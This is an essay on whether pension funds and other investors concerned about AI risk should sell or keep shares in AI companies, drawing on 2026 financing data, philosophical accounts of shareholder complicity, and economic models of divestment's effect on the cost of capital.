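# Divestment and Shareholder Engagement as Responses to Investor Complicity in AI Risk

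## How investors are tied to AI companies, and what selling and engaging mean

Divestment means selling an investment, or refusing to buy it, because of what the company does. Engagement means using an investor's position to press a company to change, through talks, letters, votes or proposals. Campaigners have urged shareholders to divest from or engage with tobacco makers, oil producers and companies in apartheid South Africa. Some investors are now considering both approaches for companies that build advanced artificial intelligence.

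Suppose a teachers' pension fund has $100 million invested in AI companies, with $90 million in shares of Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and $10 million in a private fund that holds stakes in AI start-ups. The pension fund gains when these companies do well, but its trustees have come to fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that most of the people harmed would be those who own no shares and never had a say.

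This fund is invented, but many real funds have similar ties to AI companies. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* links at least 182 pension funds, 79 public and 103 private, to 32 companies whose generative AI has current or possible military uses, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The pension funds invest in these companies through private investment funds. A venture capital firm chooses the companies and usually contributes less than five percent of the money, while pension funds and other institutions supply most of the rest.

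The trustees can sell quietly, or sell and publish their reasons. They can adopt an exclusion, a formal decision not to hold a named company, as the Swedish pension fund AP7 did with four companies linked to the Myanmar military. They can keep the shares and engage by writing to the board, meeting executives, voting against directors, or filing a shareholder proposal. A shareholder proposal is a request that a shareholder puts to a vote at the annual meeting, and in the United States it is usually advisory. Large institutions that run an organised programme of voting and engagement across all their holdings call this stewardship. The trustees could also keep what they have and buy no more, or sell most of the stake and keep enough shares to file proposals.

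An investor that sells all its shares gives up its vote. That vote may have limited influence, since several technology companies have dual-class shares, in which some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others. The $10 million in start-ups doesn't allow the investor to file shareholder proposals, which, as the Business and Human Rights Centre points out, are not available at privately held companies.

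### Where the money goes when a share changes hands

Suppose the whole $100 million is invested in one listed company, as 500,000 shares worth $200 each. The trustees sell them to an insurer, which pays the pension fund $100 million, and a registrar records the insurer as the new owner. The company still has the same amount of cash, the same number of shares outstanding and the same order for computer chips. The sale takes place on the secondary market, where investors trade existing shares with one another and the company receives nothing. Nearly all trading on a stock exchange on a normal day is of this kind.

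In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, the finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that such a sale can affect the company only indirectly. The new owner might push the company harder than the old one did, which is unlikely when the old owner sold out of concern. Or the sale might lower the share price and so raise the company's cost of capital, which is the return it must offer to attract investors and the minimum its projects must be expected to earn. If a sale raised that return from 7.8 to 8 percent, a data centre expected to return 7.9 percent would no longer be worth building. Berk and van Binsbergen derive a formula for the size of this effect, which can be used to judge whether real sales raise the cost of capital enough to matter.

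Suppose the company now creates 500,000 new shares and offers them at $200 each to pay for that data centre. This is the primary market, where a company sells new shares or debt and receives the money. If the trustees refuse to buy but the insurer takes the shares at $200, the company still collects its $100 million and the refusal costs it nothing. If the insurer will pay only $198, the company either collects $99 million or issues about 5,000 extra shares to raise the full amount, leaving existing owners with a slightly smaller share of the company. Similarly, a company that borrows $100 million at 5.1 percent instead of the 5.0 percent it had hoped for pays an extra $100,000 a year. Bond investors would call that difference ten basis points, or ten hundredths of a percentage point.

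Refusing to buy a company's new securities reduces the money it raises only to the extent that other investors don't buy them on the same terms. Berk and van Binsbergen expect others to buy them when the project is profitable, because plenty of investors will want to fund it.

The price of a company's existing shares matters to it when it is about to sell new ones or pays its staff in stock. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of new shares and recorded $8.6 billion of pay in stock (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). When it published those results, its share price dropped more than 11 percent in after-hours trading (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). At the lower price, the same number of new shares would have raised about $1.4 billion less. Analysts blamed the drop on weak growth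 in search advertising and the cost of the AI programme, which are business concerns rather than moral ones. Separating the effect of an investor's protest from that of ordinary business news requires an event study, which tests whether share prices moved abnormally in the days around an announcement.

### How companies pay for AI in late 2026

When the big technology companies paid for their growth out of profits, they issued few new shares that an investor could refuse to buy. Some were returning cash to shareholders, and Alphabet was still buying back its own shares in the autumn of 2025. The cost of data centres and chips has changed this. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Alphabet alone spent $51.4 billion,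 or about $560 million a day. The pension fund's entire stake would have covered a little over four hours of Alphabet's capital spending.

The measure to watch is free cash flow, the cash a business brings in minus its capital spending. The table lists the spending plans that Fitzgerald collected alongside the cash flows that 王 (2026), a Chinese business reporter, compared in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

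| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than they bring in. So does Oracle, a software and cloud company, with $23.1 billion in cash from operations and $28.5 billion in capital spending, according to Moltzen (2026) in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*. Microsoft brings in more than it spends. Late deliveries held its spending about $5 billion below plan, but its surplus is too large for that alone to explain.

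A company can spend more cash than it takes in and still make a profit. Alphabet reported a profit of $26.2 billion for the same three months, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years of its use, while the cash leaves at once. The companies are not close to running out of money either. Meta has over $82 billion in cash and securities, according to Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*. But the rating agency S&P, which 王 cites, expects the six largest builders to keep spending more cash than they take in through 2027 and to recover only by about 2029. Until then, outsiders have to supply part of the money.

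Much of this financing is debt. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter, in addition to new shares. In June it had announced an $84.8 billion equity raise, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of AI-related debt issued across the industry by October 2026. Citing the same Federal Reserve report, 樊's *美联储重磅报告* (2026) says AI borrowing rose from under 6 percent of the investment-grade bonds issued by non-financial companies in 2023 to about 31 percent in 2026.

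Technology companies also take on obligations through leases and guarantees. Typically, a developer borrows to build a data centre, a technology company signs a long lease on it, and the lenders rely on the technology company's promise to pay rent. The loan is recorded on the developer's books. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout*, puts such leases, contracts and guarantees at about $3 trillion for seven companies, none of it counted as their debt. Pension funds are among the holders of AI debt, as Moltzen observes, so a fund could sell all its Alphabet shares and still be lending, through its bond portfolio, to the developer of Alphabet's next data centre.

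In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Matt Brill (2026), who runs North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco, argues that credit may determine the pace of AI. He buys bonds for a living, so he may overstate their importance, but events in the autumn gave his view some support. 董, in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*, describes buyers who stepped back after a run of huge bond sales and demanded higher yields before they would return, with data centre developers paying as much as 7.2 percent on investment-grade project bonds. Hesitant lenders can therefore raise borrowing costs for AI. But these lenders hesitated because they feared losing money, and higher yields tempt such lenders back. Higher yields would not tempt the trustees, but a great many funds like theirs would have to refuse to lend to have the same effect.

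Start-ups raise money in private funding rounds by selling new shares directly to investors they pick. These primary-market deals can be very large. Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, lists a $65 billion round in May 2026. But not every private deal finances the company. About 600 employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sold stock worth $6.6 billion, according to Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors*. That money went to the employees rather than to OpenAI. A pension fund that invests through a private fund seldom gets to choose between these kinds of deals. Its best chance to refuse or set conditions is when it commits money to the fund.

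### The Anthropic share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, in an offering that mainly raised money for the company. Some companies go public mainly so that early backers can sell their shares. Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), provided for sales by both the company and existing stockholders. It stated that the company would receive nothing from the stockholders' sales, but left the amounts blank. Anthropic published the amounts when the offering closed. Buyers paid $93.5 billion for 1,127 million shares at $83 each, of which existing holders sold fewer than 24 million. The company received $91.6 billion of that money before fees, or 98 percent. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares directly from Anthropic at the same price, which brought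 the new money to about $117.6 billion.

If the trustees had put $100 million into the offering itself, about $98 million would have reached Anthropic, but none would have if they had bought on the exchange the next morning. If they had refused the offering, another investor would very probably have taken their place, since the underwriters used their full option to buy 147 million additional shares, which they normally do only when demand is strong.

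How much Anthropic needed the money depends on the time frame. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. If so, investors who refused to provide money in November could not have slowed the company's work in December. But he also finds roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that the customers whose payments are meant to cover such bills can leave at any time. Over several years, investors' willingness to keep buying new shares and bonds could matter a good deal.

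### What the trustees are worried about, and what they want to know

"AI risk" covers both harms that people already complain of and catastrophes that have not happened. Axios reports that investors talking to the bank Morgan Stanley raised job losses and electricity bills above all, along with misuse, misinformation and privacy. The use of AI to choose targets in war is another present harm. The catastrophes include an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon, or systems that their makers can no longer control, with human extinction as the worst case. Serious researchers differ enormously on how likely any of this is, and investors cannot settle the question from the companies' own accounts. Anthropic tells prospective shareholders that it exists to secure AI's benefits and mitigate its risks, while Mowshowitz complains that its prospectus plays the danger down. The trustees fear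 a catastrophe, which makes their position harder than that of an investor upset about electricity bills. That investor can check the bills each year to see whether a company has improved, but the trustees cannot measure improvement that way and would have to judge a company by its safety practices and its pace.

The trustees want to know whether selling, or staying and pressing for change, affects what the companies do, and whether it affects the fund's own responsibility. Philosophers use the word complicity for moral responsibility for one's part in a wrong that others carry out. Some hold that there are clean-hands reasons to withdraw from a wrong, which apply even if withdrawing changes nothing. The answers to the trustees' two questions can therefore differ. After the sale to the insurer, every data centre opens on schedule, but the trustees may still be right to think that they no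 longer profit from something wrong. If they stay, they might help to win a better safety policy, but they would keep collecting the dividends while they tried.

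## The moral case for selling and the moral case for staying

Whether selling changes the trustees' moral position depends on how they were connected to the company's conduct while they held the shares. A shareholder might contribute to the harm, take part in the project that causes it, profit from it, or endorse it, and selling ends some of these connections more effectively than others.

The ties are easiest to test on someone with much less power than a pension fund. Suppose a retired teacher pays a stranger $2,000 on the stock exchange for ten shares in a large AI company. The company receives none of the money, and her ten votes will never decide a ballot. Suppose also that the company is taking risks with other people's lives that it has no right to take. Many people deny that AI companies do this, but assuming it makes the arguments easier to follow.

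### Four ways a shareholder might be complicit

Sandbu (2012), in *Stakeholder Duties*, imagines a burglar who needs money for lock picks and a crowbar. Anyone who lends him the money makes the burglaries possible and shares the blame for them. The teacher has not enabled anything in this way, because the company's plans would have been the same if she had stayed out of the market. Sandbu concludes that if enabling is what makes investors responsible, hardly any investor in a listed company is responsible for what it does. Even buyers of new shares would not be responsible, since a company that sells to thousands of people doesn't depend on any one of them.

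Irvine (1987), in *The ethics of investing*, avoids that result by having investors ask whether their sort of investment, if many people made it, would enable others to do wrong. The teacher's purchase may fail this test, since people buy new shares partly because they expect to find buyers like her later. Irvine offers the test as a replacement for the rule that it is always wrong to invest in an evil company, but Larmer (1997), in *The Ethics of Investing: A Reply to William Irvine*, argues that the test presupposes that rule.

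Sandbu makes a different objection, that tests of this kind would make people who bought BP's shares from the company decades ago more responsible for its 2010 oil spill than the people who owned the company during the spill, which he finds absurd. The example works less well for a company that sells new shares while it builds, as Alphabet did in 2026, because its current share price then has some effect on what it does.

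Katz, writing about shoppers rather than investors, argues that a purchase can contribute causally to a wrong even when there are so many other buyers that it makes no difference. Similarly, a vote in a landslide helps elect the winner, who would have won without it. But shoppers add to the company's sales, while the teacher's money went to the stranger who sold her the shares. Her only contribution was her order's effect on the share price, which for ten shares is close to nothing.

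Katz draws on Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise*, which distinguishes people who commit a wrong together from people who knowingly contribute to a wrong that others commit. A contributor's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly the person acted, how much the contribution mattered, and how far the person shared the wrongdoers' purpose. A founder who controls the votes and sets the company's direction commits the wrong. An investor who bought new shares from Anthropic in November 2026 contributed money to the company, though someone else would very probably have supplied it. The teacher is much less to blame than either of them. The trustees are more to blame than she is, partly because they have thought harder about the risk and believe the company may cause a catastrophe, while she may have no idea that it could.

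Other philosophers think a person can be complicit in an outcome without affecting it. Kutz (2000) writes that "Participation means implication" in *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*. He holds that people answer for what a group does if they intentionally do their part in it. Smith (2014) illustrates this with a relay team in *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?* If one runner drops the baton, all four lose their place, although the one who dropped it gets most of the blame. On this view, the teacher can't excuse herself by saying that her ten shares changed nothing.

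In a passage that Smith quotes, Kutz denies that stockholders do anything wrong by buying stock. But he thinks that if the company has an accident and can't pay its victims, the shareholders should make up the rest in proportion to their holdings. That might work for an oil spill, but it is little use for the disasters the trustees have in mind. No group of shareholders could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe, and after human extinction there would be nobody to compensate. Kutz explains why a small shareholder might be implicated, but he gives her no reason to sell.

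Smith doubts that most shareholders take part in companies even in this sense. Many own an index fund, which buys every company on a list, or belong to a pension scheme whose manager they never chose. Others trade on patterns in prices. She thinks fewer than a quarter of investors try to evaluate a company's plans. In her view, the rest take part in the stock market rather than in any particular company, and are responsible only for the tainted gains it brings them. Farrell describes a related proposal by the Catholic ethicist Albino Barrera that people are complicit through their intention to profit from the way the market works. Smith's objection is good if the teacher holds an index fund, but much weaker if the teacher picked the company because she believes in its AI plans. Trustees who meet a company's executives can hardly claim to take part only in the market.

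Sandbu thinks delegation ties shareholders to what their company does. A company's founders authorise a board to act for them, and everyone who later buys a share takes the founders' place. He borrows an example in which Peter lets his wife Rita choose their holiday and is then committed to her choice, even before he knows what it is. In the same way, the teacher has let the board decide for her, however few shares she has and whoever sold them to her. Bondholders have only made a contract with the company, so Sandbu considers their responsibility lighter, although Norwegian policymakers decided that it was the same.

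Some legal scholars object that directors are not, in law, the shareholders' agents. Sandbu replies that the law doesn't settle whom directors represent morally. But it is hard to see what authority a small shareholder has delegated in an AI company where a founder holds most of the votes, or where the shares carry no votes, like those Anthropic sold to Google and others. Sandbu's treatment of lenders also looks strange during a building boom, because it makes the teacher more responsible than a bond investor who puts $100 million into a new data centre, even though the investor supplies new money and the teacher supplies none.

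A simpler argument is that the teacher shouldn't make money from a wrong. *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* examines several justifications for the claim that people who benefit from wrongdoing ought to give up their gains or pass them on. But it is hard to say which gains come from the wrong. The teacher hopes to sell at a higher price, so her gain would come from the next buyer. Sandbu adds that the owners of a burglar alarm company also benefit when burglaries increase, and nobody blames them for the burglaries.

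If profiting from a wrong is nonetheless the problem, selling is an odd solution. Suppose the trustees bought their 500,000 shares at $50 and sell them at $200. They give up any future gains but collect $75 million in past gains. To renounce that profit, they would have to give the money away, and it belongs to their members.

Owning a share could also express approval of the company. Smith finds this unconvincing, because most investors don't buy because of management's plans, and most managers don't treat the share price as a judgment of their work. Certainly nobody learns anything from the teacher's ten shares. A church or university that publishes its holdings is in a different position, since the company can point to it as a respectable owner. But it could keep the shares and withdraw its approval in a public statement.

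### The clean-hands argument for selling

Langtry (2002), in *The Ethics of Shareholding*, gives a careful version of the clean-hands argument, which also relies on delegation. It goes roughly like this:

1. It is generally wrong to let others commit a sustained series of wrongs on your behalf, if you can prevent that without violating their rights.
2. A company's board pursues its mission on behalf of every shareholder, however small.
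3. A small shareholder can't stop the company's wrongs, but she can stop the company from committing them on her behalf. The only way to do so is not to own the shares.
4. So it is wrong to buy shares in a company that persistently acts wrongly, unless you are able and willing to stop it.

Langtry's conclusion is about buying shares, but he thinks the authorisation lasts as long as the shareholder owns them, so the same reasoning applies to keeping them. No step in his argument depends on how a sale affects the company.

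The argument depends mostly on the second step. Langtry defends it by arguing that directors get their authority from the shareholders collectively and not just from the winning majority, in the same way that a court's ruling carries the authority of the whole court and not just of the judges who voted for it. A shareholder might reply that she never authorised anything immoral. Langtry accepts that this is usually a good defence, since someone who sends a messenger isn't normally to blame if he speeds and causes a crash. But the defence fails once a board has knowingly tolerated the wrong for years. It would be even weaker at an AI company, where the board itself approved the effort to build more powerful systems, so the shareholder can't treat it as a manager's lapse.

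Langtry doesn't think the teacher can keep her shares and withdraw her permission by writing to the board. If a client asks an agent to buy a luxury car and he buys a Jaguar, he has bought it on her behalf, even though she didn't specifically authorise a Jaguar. Langtry expects some readers to disagree, and offers them the weaker conclusion that a shareholder who can't stop the wrong may still own the shares if she takes active and adequate steps to distance herself from it.

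Even the weaker conclusion condemns a great deal of ordinary saving, because Langtry extends the argument to people who invest through a fund that will foreseeably buy shares in wrongdoers, which must include a great many index funds. He makes an exception where people would have to give up a great deal to stay out, as they would if their jobs came with a compulsory pension scheme, though he thinks they may then have a duty to lobby the scheme's board. *Saving for Retirement without Harming Others* proposes that the US government require workplace retirement plans to include socially responsible options, so that workers face less pressure to invest in companies they object to. Sandberg (2008), in *The Ethics of Investing*, criticises the standard advice to avoid unacceptable companies as too ineffective and also too rigid, because it often rests on absolute rules with very austere consequences.

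### The buyer on the other side

An investor can divest only if somebody else buys the shares. NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?* (2015) gives the example of a university that sells shares worth $10 for $9. An investor with no ethical concerns buys them and resells them at $10, which leaves the market price unchanged. In the trustees' case, the insurer will collect the dividends they gave up.

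The philosopher Steven Cahn posed a puzzle about divestment, which Gordon and Sadowsky (1989) defend against his critics in *Morally Principled Divestiture?* If it is immoral to own the shares, and immoral to entangle other people in something immoral, then selling the shares is immoral too, because the buyer ends up owning them. One critic replied that divestment is a means of applying pressure and has no moral value in itself. Another suggested that selling may be the best anyone can do in a bad situation. Gordon and Sadowsky answer that neither reply helps the people the puzzle was meant for, who believe that owning the shares is itself wrong. They also reject a comparison with resigning from an immoral job, because an employer decides independently whether to replace someone who quits, whereas the seller of a share directly entangles the buyer. The one alternative to selling that they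 mention is to renounce the shares.

A pension fund can't renounce $100 million of its members' savings, so it has to sell the shares to someone. Selling them to the insurer is probably less of a moral problem than it seems. The insurer wanted the shares and, in a market this large, could have bought them elsewhere. Because traders are so easy to replace, the sale does little harm to either the company or the insurer. The insurer may also sincerely believe that the company does more good than harm, in which case the trustees haven't tempted it to act against its conscience.

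Defenders of selling must still explain why it is worth doing. Langtry appeals to integrity, arguing that people should keep out of a wrong even when they can't prevent it, because it matters morally who does what as well as what happens. This is convincing for the teacher, whose departure deprives nobody of anything. It is less convincing for trustees with a real chance of winning a safer policy, who would be putting their own moral record ahead of other people's lives if they left to avoid taking part in a wrong.

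A more modest reply is that investors who sell are refusing to profit. Most people would agree that it is wrong to take stolen goods just because someone else will if you don't, and the same reasoning applies here. The reply would be stronger from investors who had also given up the profits they had already made.

Sellers can also condemn the company in public. In *Financing Our Final Hour*, a chapter about investors and global catastrophes, Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024) describe divestment as public shaming, meant to damage an industry's reputation and make strict regulation easier. They say it can succeed without lowering the share price. The sale has to be public to have this effect. Condemnation is not purely a clean-hands reason for selling, because much of its value depends on whether anyone listens. Investors seem to want both moral purity and moral effectiveness, and Sandberg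 and Nilsson (2011) found them struggling to choose between the two.

### The case for staying

The classic case for staying is in *The Ethical Investor* (1972), which John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann wrote with university endowments in mind. They argued that everyone has a basic duty to avoid causing social injury and to correct any they do cause, and that a company's owners share its duty. For injuries that other people cause, they proposed the Kew Gardens principle, which holds that the duty to act grows with the victim's need, one's closeness to the situation, one's ability to help, and the likelihood that nobody else will. They named it after the New York neighbourhood where a man murdered Kitty Genovese in 1964 while neighbours reportedly failed to help.

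If an AI catastrophe is a real possibility, the need for help could hardly be greater, and shareholders are closer to AI companies than most of the public is. But their ability to help is doubtful where founders control the votes. They are also not obviously the last resort, since governments, employees and customers can all put pressure on the companies.

Delegation can support staying as well as selling. If the board acts on the shareholders' behalf, they have good reason to tell it what they want, and people normally tell a misbehaving agent to stop before dismissing him. Sandbu allows that shareholders' responsibility may require them to sell in some cases, and in others to vote against the wrongdoing even if they lose money by it. He also accepts that powerlessness might excuse them.

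Another argument for keeping shares is that if nearly every pension and index fund involves its members in some company's wrongs, most people can't avoid taking part, but they may be able to choose how. Few people accuse voters of complicity for staying in a flawed democracy and campaigning to improve it. Shareholders who press companies for moral reasons may deserve to be judged similarly. The comparison isn't perfect, because leaving a country is much harder than selling a share, and shareholders, unlike citizens, receive dividends.

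Sandberg finds engagement just as ineffective as avoidance for individuals, and defends more radical alternatives, such as making as much money as possible and giving it to worthwhile charities. This may be right for the teacher. If her shares rise by 10 percent, $200 given to a good charity could easily do more than her ten votes. But the advice is hard to accept for anyone who thinks it wrong to profit from harm, because following it means holding the most profitable shares whatever the company does. Trustees can't follow it with money they owe to pensioners.

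### When engagement is more than an excuse

An investor who engages goes on collecting dividends, and talks with a company can last as long as both sides find them convenient. Catholic Bridge, a religious website, tells a questioner that he may own funds that profit from wrongdoing if he has no morally better way to meet his needs, looks into what the funds buy, does not deliberately join in the wrongdoing, and does what he can to persuade management to right the wrongs he learns of. These conditions are sensible for an individual judging his own conscience, but an institution can too easily claim to have made the effort.

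The trustees could make their claim easier to check by stating exactly what they want from the company. They could ask it to publish the test results that would make it stop training a model, and to let outside auditors confirm that it keeps to these limits. Asking it to take safety seriously would be no use, because it will say that it already does. They could then set a deadline, perhaps the annual meeting after next, and commit publicly to selling if the company hasn't complied by then. Kemp and colleagues cite the asset manager Legal & General, which warned companies two years before it divested.

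The commitment to sell may put little pressure on the company, since a sale might barely affect its finances. The commitment is useful mainly because it binds the trustees, who profit from delay and would otherwise judge for themselves whether the talks were going well. A rigid deadline could force them to sell just as the company was about to give way, so they might allow one extension if the company had already taken a specific step.

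None of this would satisfy Langtry's main argument, which requires that shareholders be able to stop the wrong, not just try to. It might satisfy his weaker version, if serious, public pressure counts as keeping one's distance. *The Ethical Investor* sets a less demanding standard, a genuine attempt by owners who have some ability to help. An attempt by owners without that ability does little for anyone but themselves.

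Kemp and colleagues offer more detailed guidance on when to stop talking. They describe six tactics, running from the least confrontational to the most:

- contest: use votes and shareholder proposals to change the company's policy
- protest: criticise it at annual meetings, lobby its executives or take it to court
- request: ask governments for new rules
- divest
- reinvest in alternatives that reduce the danger
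- acquest: buy the company in order to change it or shut it down

They recommend contest and protest for as long as investors can reasonably expect to change the company within about five to ten years, depending on how urgent the threat is. When investors can no longer expect this, they should turn to the other tactics. To judge their chances, they should ask whether the harmful activity is central to the business, whether new spending is moving away from it, and whether years of pressure have produced any clear victories.

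Five years looks too long for AI, given how fast the companies are building. The question about the business also has different answers for different companies in the trustees' portfolio. Google gave up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone images after its employees objected, and it had plenty of other business. Anthropic would have little other business if it stopped building advanced models, so investors have almost no chance of persuading it to stop, though they might persuade it to build more carefully. Kemp and colleagues add that a company with a dominant founder can change quickly if someone persuades the founder. Engagement can therefore still work at a company with dual-class shares, but it can depend on one person's judgement.

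### When the harm is a risk

The arguments so far have assumed that the company is doing wrong. No AI catastrophe has happened, and one may never happen. The companies could still be doing wrong, because it can be wrong to endanger people even if they come to no harm. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people he passed. But people put up with aeroplanes flying over their houses, because the danger is small, the benefits are widespread and the operators take care. So the trustees need a view on how large the danger from AI is, whether the company takes proper precautions, and whether the people it endangers have any say. Langtry's argument concerns a shareholder who knows that the company is doing wrong, so it applies less to the trustees the less sure they are of this.

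Kemp and colleagues prefer not to set a minimum probability. They suggest that investors attend to plausible risks, those consistent with existing scientific knowledge. They consider it immoral to fund or profit from endangering future generations, and say that institutions should at least take a "Financial Hippocratic Oath" not to contribute to global risk through their investments. This approach is attractively simple, but an investor in AI will soon need probabilities. It is plausible that AI will help someone make a biological weapon, and also that it will help researchers make a vaccine against one. To weigh these possibilities against each other, the investor needs some idea of how likely each is.

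In the chapter, Kemp and colleagues are lukewarm about applying investor campaigns to AI. They argue that campaigns work best with an obvious villain, a safer alternative to invest in, good organisation and strong leverage over the companies. They rate advanced AI as "mixed" for villains and for alternatives, because the same companies do dangerous work and safety research, and "medium" for leverage. They knew of no campaign to move money away from dangerous AI. For technologies with both good and bad uses, they recommend starting with talks on guidelines, such as a promise to disclose all contracts in areas of concern, and escalating against companies that refuse.

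When the possible harm is enormous, even a tiny influence can seem worth having. If there is a 1 percent chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 million lives. Engagement by the trustees that removed one millionth of that danger would save 80 lives on average, a large benefit for the effort of writing letters and attending meetings. Selling the shares would do as much good if it reduced the danger by the same amount. But nobody can measure so small an effect, or even be sure whether it helps or harms, since pressure that slows a careful company might help a careless rival. Anyone who uses this calculation to justify keeping the shares should be wary of it, because it supports the convenient choice.

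Kemp and colleagues also give a reason for acting that doesn't depend on complicity. Large pension funds own shares across the whole economy, so a disaster that one company causes would damage their other investments. Kemp and colleagues want these funds to go beyond the Hippocratic oath and use their investments to protect the world from catastrophe. They accept that nobody can escape a global disaster by choosing different shares. Selling would leave pensioners in as much danger as before, so trustees would still have reason to press governments for stricter rules.

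## What economic models predict about selling and voting

An investor's own moral position is the only reason to sell shares in an AI company unless the sale affects the company financially, for example by making it harder to build data centres. Economists have estimated how much selling affects companies and have compared selling with voting. Their models deal with pollution and similar harms, so applying them to AI requires some justification.

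### How a boycott of shares raises a company's costs

*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) presented the first formal model of divestment. The model starts from the facts that someone must hold every share and that investors want a higher expected return for holding more risk.

In a simple model, ten equally rich investors each own a tenth of every company. Shares are risky, so they pay on average 6 percentage points a year more than a safe deposit, which is just enough to make people hold them. If one investor sells all their shares, the other nine must each hold a ninth of every company, which is about 11 percent more risk. They will accept it only if the premium also rises by about 11 percent, to about 6.67 points. Share prices fall until the expected premium reaches that level, and companies then have to offer the higher return on any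 new money they raise.

In the model of Heinkel and colleagues, ethical investors shun only the companies that pollute. A polluter can win them back by cleaning up, and it will do so if the gain in its share price exceeds the clean-up costs. So divestment can change companies even if the sellers never speak to them, provided the price drops far enough.

### The size of the effect

Berk and van Binsbergen estimate the size of the effect in a model with two kinds of investors, those who refuse to hold the targeted companies and those who will hold anything at the right price. Their approximation is:

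*change in cost of capital ≈ market risk premium × V × g/(1 − g) × (1 − r²)*

The market risk premium is the extra return that shares pay over safe assets. V is the targeted companies' fraction of the stock market's value, and g is the fraction of investors' wealth held by those who divest. The correlation r measures how closely the targeted shares move with all the others, from 0 if there is no relationship to 1 if they always move together.

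When one investor in ten left the imaginary market, g was 0.1, so the burden on each remaining investor grew by g/(1 − g), or one ninth. Multiplying six percent by one ninth gives the extra 0.67 points. The other two terms make the effect smaller. One reflects the fact that investors usually shun only part of the market, which leaves the others less to absorb. The other, 1 − r², is the part of the variation in the shunned shares' returns that other shares can't reproduce. An investor who buys more of the shunned shares can sell some of her other shares to make room. If the two kinds rise and fall together, this hardly changes her risk, so she needs hardly any discount.

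Berk and van Binsbergen's baseline uses the large American companies that the index provider FTSE leaves out of its socially responsible index. These companies make up 27 percent of the market's value. Their correlation with the companies in the index is 0.93, so other shares can reproduce about 86 percent of their movements (r² ≈ 0.86). About 2 percent of mutual fund money is in funds with a social or environmental purpose. With these figures and a risk premium of 6 percent, the cost of capital changes by 0.44 basis points, or $44,000 a year on a billion-dollar project.

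The inputs for AI are less certain. For illustration, the last three rows of the table use a market share of 35 percent for AI companies and a correlation of 0.8 with the rest of the market.

| Case | Share of market targeted | Correlation | Wealth that divests | Change in cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27% | 0.93 | 2% | 0.44 basis points |
| Highest estimate of ethical money | 27% | 0.93 | 33% | 10.6 basis points |
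| Narrower set of targets | 18% | 0.8 | 2% | 0.79 basis points |
| AI, illustrative | 35% | 0.8 | 2% | about 1.5 basis points |
| AI, illustrative | 35% | 0.8 | 20% | about 19 basis points |
| AI, illustrative | 35% | 0.8 | 50% | about 76 basis points |

A change of 1.5 basis points would raise a required return of 7.8 percent to 7.815 percent, which no company would notice. A change of 19 basis points would raise it to 7.99 percent, enough to rule out the data centre that was expected to return 7.9 percent. But probably no executive can forecast the return on an AI data centre to within a fifth of a percentage point. Both figures also slightly overstate the effect on the targeted companies, because the formula measures the gap in the cost of capital between them and the others, and part of that gap arises because divestors invest more in the others and make their capital cheaper.

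The trustees alone would have almost no effect on the cost of capital. If their $100 million of AI shares is 35 percent of all the shares they own, they have about $286 million in the stock market. The American market was worth about $50 trillion in 2021. Divestment by an investor of the trustees' size would change the cost of capital by less than a thousandth of a basis point, or about $430 a year on a $10 billion data centre.

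### Which assumptions matter most

Lowering the correlation from 0.93 to 0.8 makes the result 2.7 times as large. The right figure for AI is hard to know, because many companies that an AI divestor might keep, such as chip makers, electricity suppliers and builders, also depend on the AI boom. The more those companies' shares move with the shares of AI companies, the more easily other investors can swap one for the other.

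The full formula also multiplies by the ratio of the targeted shares' variance to the market's. Berk and van Binsbergen drop this ratio because it was close to one for the companies they studied, but it may not be for AI companies. If AI shares are one and a half times as volatile as the market, the ratio is 2.25, and the estimate rises from 1.5 basis points to about 3.5.

The formula also assumes that everyone who doesn't divest will buy more of a company when its shares get cheaper. Index funds don't do this, since they hold each company in proportion to its market value. If index funds held half of the remaining wealth, the other investors would have to buy all the divested shares, and the effect would roughly double. With both adjustments, divestment by investors holding 2 percent of wealth would raise AI companies' cost of capital by about 7 basis points, and divestment by investors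 holding 20 percent would raise it by about 85.

Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that socially responsible investors would need over 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect. Entering 80 percent into their baseline formula gives about 88 basis points, nearly the same as the adjusted AI figure for 20 percent. Their threshold may therefore be too high for AI, although persuading the owners of a fifth of the stock market to give up AI shares would still be extremely hard. Their conclusion that a small group can do very little holds under all these changes.

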